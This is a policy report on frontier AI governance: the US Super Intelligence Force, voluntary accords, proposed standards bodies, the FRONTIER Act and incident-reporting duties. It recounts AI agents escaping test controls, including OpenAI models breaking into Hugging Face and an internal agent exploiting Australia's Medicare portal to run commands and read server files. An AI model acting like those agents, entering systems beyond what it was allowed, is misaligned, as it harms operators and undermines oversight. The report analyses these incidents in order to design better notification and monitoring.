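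*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes the central instruction of the Force's charter, which is to plan for threats that AI makes possible "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. This is also the usual complaint against self-regulation, so the charter warns against the main danger of the policy the Force is supposed to carry out. The Force must also review how the government handles reports of security breaches and recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers.

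*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Accounts differ on what the 120 days are for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force's report on risks and opportunities was due within that time, but according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House said it had established the group itself for 120 days. If the group disbands in February, it will have supervised the accord for less than two weeks after the last of the December deadlines.

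It divided its work among three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The President's science advisers are to write a study of the risks, including those to critical infrastructure. Clayton and Cairncross were to lead a separate working group on putting the accord into practice. Cairncross lost his post five weeks later, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has replaced him in the group.

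The Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" after incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At that point developers had no agreed procedure. According to the White House's account of the October meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the Force would develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) To know whether its notification was late, a developer would need to know which incidents to report, how soon and to whom.

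The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Kupor suggested that independent auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and bring enforcement cases. He added that officials would not simply take the companies' word that they had tested their products properly. This would be real supervision if officials could see the audits. The accord does not give them that right, so they would have to negotiate for it or rely on their existing investigative powers.

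### From an accord to an organisation

The accord calls for each company to regulate itself and discuss standards with the others. A self-regulatory organisation goes further, because its members set common rules and it can punish those that break them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees securities brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, and that its members' fees fund this work. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled broker can generally no longer do that business. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears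 appeals against its penalties. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

Hassabis proposed an AI standards body on this pattern on 14 July. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. In time the body would write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The rules could cover open models as well as closed ones, which would fill the largest gap in the August framework. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough.

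Nadella, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all praised the plan, according to Claims Journal (2026), and within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Bessent had helped develop. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) says that Amodei wanted stronger oversight from a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block model releases from its first day. He has since signed the accord, but that does not mean he thinks self-regulation is enough.

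Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). As of early December 2026, no such body appears to exist. The accord the companies signed in September is much weaker than the plan several of their leaders praised in July, because it has no common tests, shared inspectors or power to keep a model off the market.

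It is uncertain whether the Super Intelligence Force will change this. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write its safety and security standards. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, Clayton cited finance as an example of government and companies managing risk together, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ lập “Lực lượng Siêu trí tuệ”, chạy đua với Trung Quốc*. The same article quotes a White House official as saying that AI risk management would still rely mainly on self-regulation. The Force does not appear to have approved any such organisation since then.

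Developers may need legal powers more than permission to regulate themselves. They can already form a private association, as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic did in 2023 when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. But they would need the government's help to make rivals join and to keep a model that failed the association's tests off the market. FINRA has comparable powers because of federal statutes, so an AI body would probably need an act of Congress too. The Force can recommend such an act, and Clayton has said it will discuss what Congress might do, but it cannot grant those powers itself.

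### Vinh Nguyen's proposals

The most detailed advice on how to build such a body comes from Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer. But they want to settle its design before it opens, because they think a badly designed body would have to start again after its first crisis. Kat Duffy told the Lawfare podcast that she was not surprised that this administration prefers an industry-friendly mechanism.

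Their first concern is money. The nearest parallel they see to developers paying for their own evaluations is the credit-rating business before 2008, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's public majority offers some protection, but they warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own. They would therefore split the work into three parts with separate funding:

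- Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results would be comparable.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. They suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, for national security, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

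The accord does something close to what they warn against, since each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

Their second concern is access, which developers currently grant to evaluators at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year agreements that combine a developer's funding with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the developer cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This would matter to operators because some of the agents that strayed into other organisations' systems did so during tests, before any release that might have triggered a review.

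They also see a problem that FINRA has never had, because an AI evaluator's findings could be secrets of national importance and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearance would pass on threat intelligence to help evaluators design better tests, but the government would not write the tests. Operators could use the public ratings, though these might not include what a power company needs to know about its own equipment.

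They would also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, because models change after testing. They would have the body say plainly that its early findings are provisional. That would weaken Hassabis's plan to quickly make passing the tests a condition of sale, since a provisional result is a poor basis for banning a product. To reduce the shortage of evaluators, they suggest scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that would stop evaluators from using the job as a step towards employment at a developer.

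Nguyen returned to the subject in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), published three days after Trump announced the Force. He argued that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust will require the industry to work with the government and other major stakeholders. His priorities also included the security of open-weight models and talks with China.

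### Operators and the public have no seat

The main objection is that the people who would suffer from a failure had no part in making the accord. Five of the six signatories develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that the others use. No bank, utility or hospital signed, nor did any organisation that represents the public. The companies will write the standards at their own meetings, and the auditors will report to the companies' boards.

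At the December meeting, officials and the signatories repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the companies whose discoveries had caused the worry helped to deliver it. The White House named no bank among those present, although banks depend on cryptography for nearly everything they do.

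Supporters can point to Trump's statement when he created the Force that it would coordinate the government's dealings with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations, Critical Infrastructure Providers, and Super Intelligence Companies", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. After the Force's first meeting, the White House said that the Force would consult consumer protection groups and civil liberties advocates, among others. The Force also has Kupor's committee on critical infrastructure.

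This answers part of the objection, because an operator that knows about a danger will have someone in government to tell. But officials can ignore what a utility tells them, and the Force does not write the companies' standards. Operators would have more influence if they could vote on the standards or nominate an auditor.

Supporters could also fairly argue that individual operators would add little to a body that tests AI models. There are thousands of them, and a water utility with a single IT person could not judge whether a developer's monitoring was adequate. But the information-sharing centres already represent whole sectors, and each could nominate someone with the right skills who knows things that developers do not, such as which industrial controllers a test should include. CAISI's tests mostly leave out operational technology, and a standards body designed only by developers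 could easily do the same.

Even the more careful proposals provide for the public better than for operators. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest organisations and allied governments, but not for operators. They would also protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, and they say that a body that excludes the affected public will not earn the trust it needs. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on his board, but he does not mention operators.

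The reporting system that Michael is building could help operators sooner than a board seat would. The White House has described a system in which laboratories warn the government. If the final procedure also required someone to alert the organisation whose systems a model had entered, operators would get warnings that the accord does not give them.

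## The third view: agreement works only on top of binding duties

The third view is that voluntary agreements can add to legal duties but cannot replace them. Its supporters want Congress to set minimum requirements for frontier developers. Developers, authorities and operators could then use a compact for matters that are hard to write into a statute, such as which utilities should get early access to a particular model. Some frontier developers say they want such a law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, argued that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions".

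### Why promises may not be enough

A careless developer has more reason to stay out of a pledge than one that already tests its models carefully, because signing would require it to hire people and delay releases. The American arrangements of 2026 leave large gaps. Only six companies signed the September accord, and the August framework did not cover open-weight models. A hospital has no easy way to tell a careful developer that declined to sign from a careless one, but a legal duty would apply to both.

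Operators also have to plan further ahead than developers do. Suppose a water company expects a month of early access to each powerful new model, and books contractors and a plant shutdown to fix any flaws the model finds. If the developer then releases its model at once in response to a rival's launch, the company has paid for preparations it can't use, and attackers can look for the same flaws before the shutdown begins. Government promises can be just as unreliable. The June order gives operators no enforceable right to help, and the White House replaced the official implementing it less than six months later. Congress had a similar worry about electricity when it made the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout.

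A statute could also restrain officials. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to regulate frontier developers. Its August plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says the administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law could set out what officials must show before they stop a release and let the developer challenge them in court, which should appeal even to companies that dislike regulation.

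### RAND's study of compliance regimes

The best evidence on how to design such duties comes from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American regimes that make firms in high-risk industries, including nuclear, chemicals and health care, adopt common security standards. The study also draws on a literature review and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It covers how developers protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe for operators. That protection still matters to operators because a thief who copied a model could use it without the developer's monitoring.

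The researchers found that four elements were critical:

- *Leadership and institutional capacity* means the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- *Security requirements* set out how firms must protect their systems, data and sites.
- *Compliance verification* covers the audits, inspections and reports that show whether firms meet the requirements.
- *Enforcement mechanisms* include penalties and the loss of benefits, such as a certificate.

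Where one of these was underdeveloped or badly run, fewer firms complied and gaps in security were more common. The September accord looks weak by this standard, since the signatories set their own requirements and nobody can penalise them for falling short. But passing a law would not fix everything, because Congress could create penalties much faster than anyone could find people who can examine a frontier model.

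The study provides more evidence on how to build a compliance regime than on whether to have one, because all seven cases were compliance regimes and it did not compare them with similar industries that lacked one.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched three compliance regimes for AI security and a fourth model that relies on self-regulation. The ratings below are their judgements about designs that nobody has tried on frontier AI.

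| Model | Why developers would comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law, with penalties and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Reputation, and public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
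| Self-regulation with government collaboration | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

All four leave some room for a compact. Self-regulation with government collaboration is already a compact between developers and authorities. The researchers suggest using it to set standards, share intelligence, and give developers access to the government's staff vetting and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Industry-led certification would work like a membership contract, because a developer could choose whether to join but would then have to accept audits. Authorisation for federal use is also voluntary, since a developer that did not want government customers could ignore it. A bank or power company could make the same authorisation a condition of its own contracts.

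Government-enforced standards rely least on consent, but developers and authorities can still share intelligence or run tests together under them. The third view combines such standards with this cooperation. The researchers think strict government standards may be warranted if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter models if decision-makers consider the risks smaller.

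### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed legislative text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest training runs reach. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
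- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check every year that it had.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough as well as whether the developer followed it.

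The verifier would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften the findings before officials saw them. Under the accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's own board. A developer that broke the bill's main rules could pay up to $1 million per day of violation.

The bill's safety standard is looser than these penalties suggest. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each was. This could work badly for operators, because the benefits of a model might be spread over millions of users while a few utilities bore most of the risk. The bill also counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion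 in damage. Cutting off one town's water for a day would probably not qualify.

Under the bill, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident whatever the damage, so a developer would probably have to report an agent that strayed into a utility's network. The developer would report to the Commerce Department but would not have to tell the utility. The utility could file its own report if it noticed the intrusion, but officials would have to review only developers' reports; they "may" review reports from the public. In a compact, developers could promise to warn the affected operator directly.

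The bill would also allow for early access. If a developer had given a model to others in confidence for security reasons, it could delay its public report on that model, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department first. A group of banks could therefore try out a model before attackers knew what it could do.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days, then issue a renewable final order lasting 90 days. Courts could hear almost no challenge before the final order. An order could apply to particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could stop public access while letting a power company keep using the model for maintenance. But the Secretary would have to consult only the department's own under secretary for AI security, so an operator that depended on the model would have no guaranteed say.

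These orders would be the only way for the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have ruled out some of the pressure that officials put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, though the government could argue that it had acted on other grounds, such as export control.

Even this bill would miss some of the firms that most need checking. A developer that had spent $9 billion over three years would not need a licensed verifier, however capable its models. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so dangerous models could fall below them as training became more efficient. Fines would also be hard to collect from a foreign developer that had no American business and posted its model online.

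### OpenAI's proposals

In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to require risk evaluations, public safety frameworks, annual outside audits and incident reports. It also wanted CAISI to become permanent and, once it had enough staff and equipment, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend precautions but could not block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

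In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) examined what each provision would need to work. She noted that if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. A developer could also benefit if Congress underfunded the agency meant to test its models.

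Khan's other main concern was that Congress might override state laws before the federal system was ready. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, but many of the federal tests would not exist when the law passed. California's law, which is already in force, could therefore stop applying years before its replacement worked. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could do the job. Khan also thought that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than the new private industry of assessors that OpenAI proposed.

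She contrasted the blueprint with the one Anthropic published eight days later. Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The difference matters to operators because, under OpenAI's system, a hospital would learn that a model had done badly in a test, but the developer could still release it the next day.

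OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate could mean that a developer must have its model tested before release, as in June, but it would be a real change only if the model also had to pass.

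OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* followed on 21 October, after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of their hacking skill. The June blueprint had called for companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that wording would not cover models that escaped from an internal test. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both cover models that a developer uses only internally.

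In October OpenAI also proposed duties for operators. It wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer AI applications, and users to secure the systems they control. A bank or hospital that used AI would then have legal duties. This seems fair in principle, since a developer can't fix a utility's weak passwords. But a small water company would need help to comply, and a compact could provide some, such as free access to models that find flaws.

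### ARI's plan

ARI would give the government a larger role than OpenAI or the FRONTIER Act would. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for any developer that had trained a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. New standards could not offer the public less protection than the old ones. Developers that regulate themselves can weaken their safety commitments, but under ARI's proposal they could not go below the federal minimum.

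Government examiners would test the models and inspect each developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve teams continuously supervise the largest American banks. Accredited private verifiers could later help check whether developers followed their own frameworks, but the government would always decide whether those frameworks met the federal standards. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator.

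| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI, June | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework? | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Developer | Developer, within binding federal standards |
| Who checks it? | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Outside auditors; CAISI also tests the models | Government examiners, later with private verifiers |
| Who can stop a release? | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Only the developer | Senior officials, in an emergency |
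| What happens to state laws? | States cannot impose new duties on the same subjects | Federal law overrides them on the same risks | States can set stricter rules |

ARI would give courts a much quicker check on emergency orders than the FRONTIER Act would. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

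The two proposals also differ on how far private verifiers should be liable for their mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. So a power company could not recover the cost of wrecked equipment from a verifier that had carelessly approved a developer's precautions. ARI might allow limited protection while government examiners were checking the same things, but would reduce it once the system relied mainly on private verifiers. ARI's approach gives verifiers a stronger reason to be careful, though fewer firms may want the work.

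### How far legislation has moved

No federal law of this kind appears to be in force as of early December 2026. In early June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act text is dated 22 July, names only Obernolte as its sponsor, and leaves the bill number and committee blank. It is unclear whether any committee has taken it up since. In September, OpenAI was still asking Congress to act.

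This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Obernolte or someone else could reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote. For now, operators cannot rely on any of the duties in these proposals.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

A separate ARI report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the new sector would include frontier models, the data centres and chips they run on, and the platforms that deliver them to customers. CISA, which already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors, would lead on cyber threats.

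Designation would make developers eligible for services that the government gives operators, often for free, such as threat intelligence and help responding to attacks. The government would also be recognising that other sectors increasingly depend on a few models, so an attack on one developer could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already deals with problems that cross sectors.

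These benefits mostly protect AI companies from attackers. Operators also need protection from what the companies' models can do. Designation would not by itself require a developer to test a model or report an escape, though it might bring developers under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Its main value for a compact would be to give developers and operators a regular channel to the same agency.

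That agency would need enough staff and authority to do the job. CISA has lost staff, and the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Matt Hayden, a former senior Homeland Security official, predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. He expects frontier models to eventually count as critical infrastructure, possibly within an existing sector such as information technology.

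### Developers that support both

Developers can support legislation and still join voluntary schemes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the September accord, and according to ARI, each has published a blueprint for federal legislation. All three also signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defences.

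The letter has more than a hundred signatories, including Microsoft, Citi, U.S. Bank and Deutsche Telekom. They are a broader group than the signatories of the accord, which no operator signed. But the published list includes no hospital, electricity company or water utility. It also doesn't include Meta or xAI, which both signed the accord. So a voluntary effort can attract many companies and still miss important developers and the operators least able to protect themselves.

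Developers may have mixed motives for supporting a law. A single federal law would spare them from following different rules in each state. Compliance costs might also keep out new competitors, and Khan warned that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act lowers this barrier by reserving its most expensive duties for the richest developers, but that leaves weaker checks on everyone else.

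### Would rules go out of date or discourage candour?

Critics of regulation fear that Congress would write rules for today's models and leave them in place for decades. The proposals partly address this fear. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. ARI's proposal would update standards on a fixed cycle and end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

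Even so, binding rules would probably change more slowly than private ones. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed change, consider comments and give reasons, and they would probably struggle to do this every three months, as Hassabis wants his standards body to update its tests. Khan pointed out that four years after the 2022 law passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report under it. She also defended the slow process, because public consultation makes it harder for companies to capture their regulator. The best compromise is probably to put lasting duties in the statute, such as testing models and reporting escapes, and leave the contents of the tests to a body that can change them quickly.

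The worry that penalties discourage candour is harder to answer. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect those that corrected their own filing errors in good faith. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential and punish developers for failing to report. Developers would then also take a risk by staying silent, which they often don't under a voluntary scheme.

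But a truthful report could still hurt the developer that makes it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might lead the Secretary to suspend the model, and state attorneys general could obtain the reports on request and sue over violations. Under ARI's plan, a developer that complied with the rules could still be sued under state law. Neither proposal would do much to encourage reports of near misses, such as an agent that probed a utility's network and gave up. If the law does not require such a report, the developer has to volunteer it, and will be more willing to do so if it trusts the operator and the government not to use the report against it.

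## Who should be responsible for what

All three views need a list of which party does what. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published one in November 2024, and much of its advice still makes sense. The list gives less advice on what the parties should tell each other when something goes wrong.

### The 2024 framework

DHS's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) addressed cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. It asked developers to build in security from the start, evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and support independent assessments of models that posed a higher risk to infrastructure. It asked operators to keep people in charge of important decisions, be open about how they used AI, and share data on how well the systems worked. Cloud companies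 were asked to vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity, and public bodies to develop standards, fund research and help operators adopt AI safely.

All of this was voluntary, as a Morrison Foerster (2025) client briefing noted. DHS wrote the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which had concluded that each group needed clear guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The board included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief executives of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Operators therefore helped write the framework, whereas they had no part in writing the September 2026 accord.

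DHS intended the framework to be a living document, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), but it lost its political support within ten weeks. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the law firm Alston & Bird listed among the policies the framework was meant to complement. DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees at about the same time, which left nobody on the board to revise the text. There appears to have been no later edition.

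### Duties at four stages

Other documents fill some of the gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate's (the country's digital intelligence agency) *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* and NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* advise organisations on protecting their systems. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add reporting duties for operators once its rules take effect.

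The table below combines these with the June executive order and the September accord. The duties marked "inferred" are this report's suggestions, based on the gaps between these documents and on the Medicare case that follows.

| Stage | Developer | Operator | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | DHS: evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities. Accord: monitor it during training so that it does not enter outside systems. | Australian Signals Directorate: make a named executive accountable for AI risks. Inferred: publish a security contact that someone answers at any hour. | June order: test the model's skill at cyber operations. Inferred: give developers one contact who can reach any operator. |
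| At installation | DHS: be open with customers about the model and its risks. Inferred: warn the operator before changing the model. | DHS: keep people in charge of important decisions. Inferred: record which equipment the model can reach. | June order: make security tools easier for small operators to obtain. |
| In operation | DHS: watch for unusual or malicious activity. | Australian Signals Directorate: patch more often and accept brief outages. NCSC New Zealand: replace or isolate old systems. | June order: rank software flaws and coordinate their repair. |
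| After an incident | Inferred: tell the affected operator within 24 hours and the authority within 72, even if some facts are missing. Inferred: make an engineer who knows the case available within a day. | CIRCIA, not yet in force: report serious incidents within 72 hours. Inferred: acknowledge a developer's warning the same day. | Inferred: pass the warning to every agency with a role in the response within a day. |

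Existing documents cover most of the first three stages, but hardly any include penalties for a company or operator that does not comply. The last row is mostly inference.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what the last row would have changed. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

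The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed the server's files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

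The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia 83 days later, on 10 September. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, so for 88 days after the agent got in, anyone else who found the hole could have used it.

Most of that time passed before OpenAI noticed. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was doing the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without that break-in, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

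The duty to monitor agents during training would have shortened this delay the most. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, where the company said that it now monitors models in real time and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). But in 2024 DHS had asked developers to watch for unusual activity, and OpenAI's chief executive sat on the board that helped write the request. A duty to monitor probably needs someone outside the monitoring team to check that the alarms work.

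Services Australia did not notice the agent either. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The national auditor had already found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. A compact therefore cannot rely on operators to detect every intrusion, though the agency's failure to notice this one does not excuse OpenAI.

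The second delay was the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Kwon said the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, and that it had since learned that partial information is better than none. A 24-hour duty would have brought the warning forward by four weeks, to about 13 August. For this to work, the 24 hours have to start when the developer reasonably believes that its agent got in. If they started when the developer finished investigating, OpenAI could have taken the same 29 days and still met the deadline.

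Then the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours, although the agency's security operations centre works around the clock. Kwon told the inquiry that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A published contact that someone always answers would have removed most of this delay, especially if the developer had to telephone when nobody acknowledged its message.

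Services Australia needed four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but on 17 September the Australian Signals Directorate was still arranging a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. A duty to make an engineer available within a day would have helped only if the agency had taken up the offer. The agency could have shut the portal first and investigated afterwards, since taking a statistics page offline for a few days does little harm. A water company could not shut down its pump controllers before investigating, so a compact should let the operator decide whether to shut a system down first.

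The warning also moved slowly inside the government. The Australian Signals Directorate heard about it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. If OpenAI had told a national contact when it told Services Australia, and that contact had a list of whom to alert, all of them could have known within a day.

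If every clause had worked, the portal might have been offline within two or three days of the access. If the notification clauses alone had worked, it would still have stayed open for about eight weeks, because OpenAI could not report access it had not noticed.

### What to report, and Australia's response

A 24-hour duty could also produce too many warnings. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing around 50 petabytes of data. If developers had to report every odd request an agent made to a website, a utility with one IT worker could not read all the warnings. A sensible threshold would require a warning within 24 hours only if the agent got past an access control, changed something, or opened material not meant for the public. The Medicare agent met all three conditions. Developers could report less serious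 contacts in a monthly summary.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). On 10 November his government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of them, says the government should "consider" compulsory reporting with time limits. Officials are also to look at a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

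Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise developers that did not notify the government "rapidly". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and that the recommendations did not create a reporting duty or set a start date.

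Bot Mutiny lists six obligations for developers, which include notifying the government but not the organisation whose systems the model entered. The Medicare case makes this gap in the plans easy to miss because Services Australia is part of the government, so a duty to tell the government would have come close to a duty to tell the operator. If an agent got into a private power company, the developer could notify Canberra on time while the company knew nothing.

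### Notification deadlines

The main American and European rules have the same gap.

| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Who reports | Deadline | Who is told | Must a developer tell the affected operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Final rule under White House review | Operators in 16 sectors | 72 hours for a serious incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | No |
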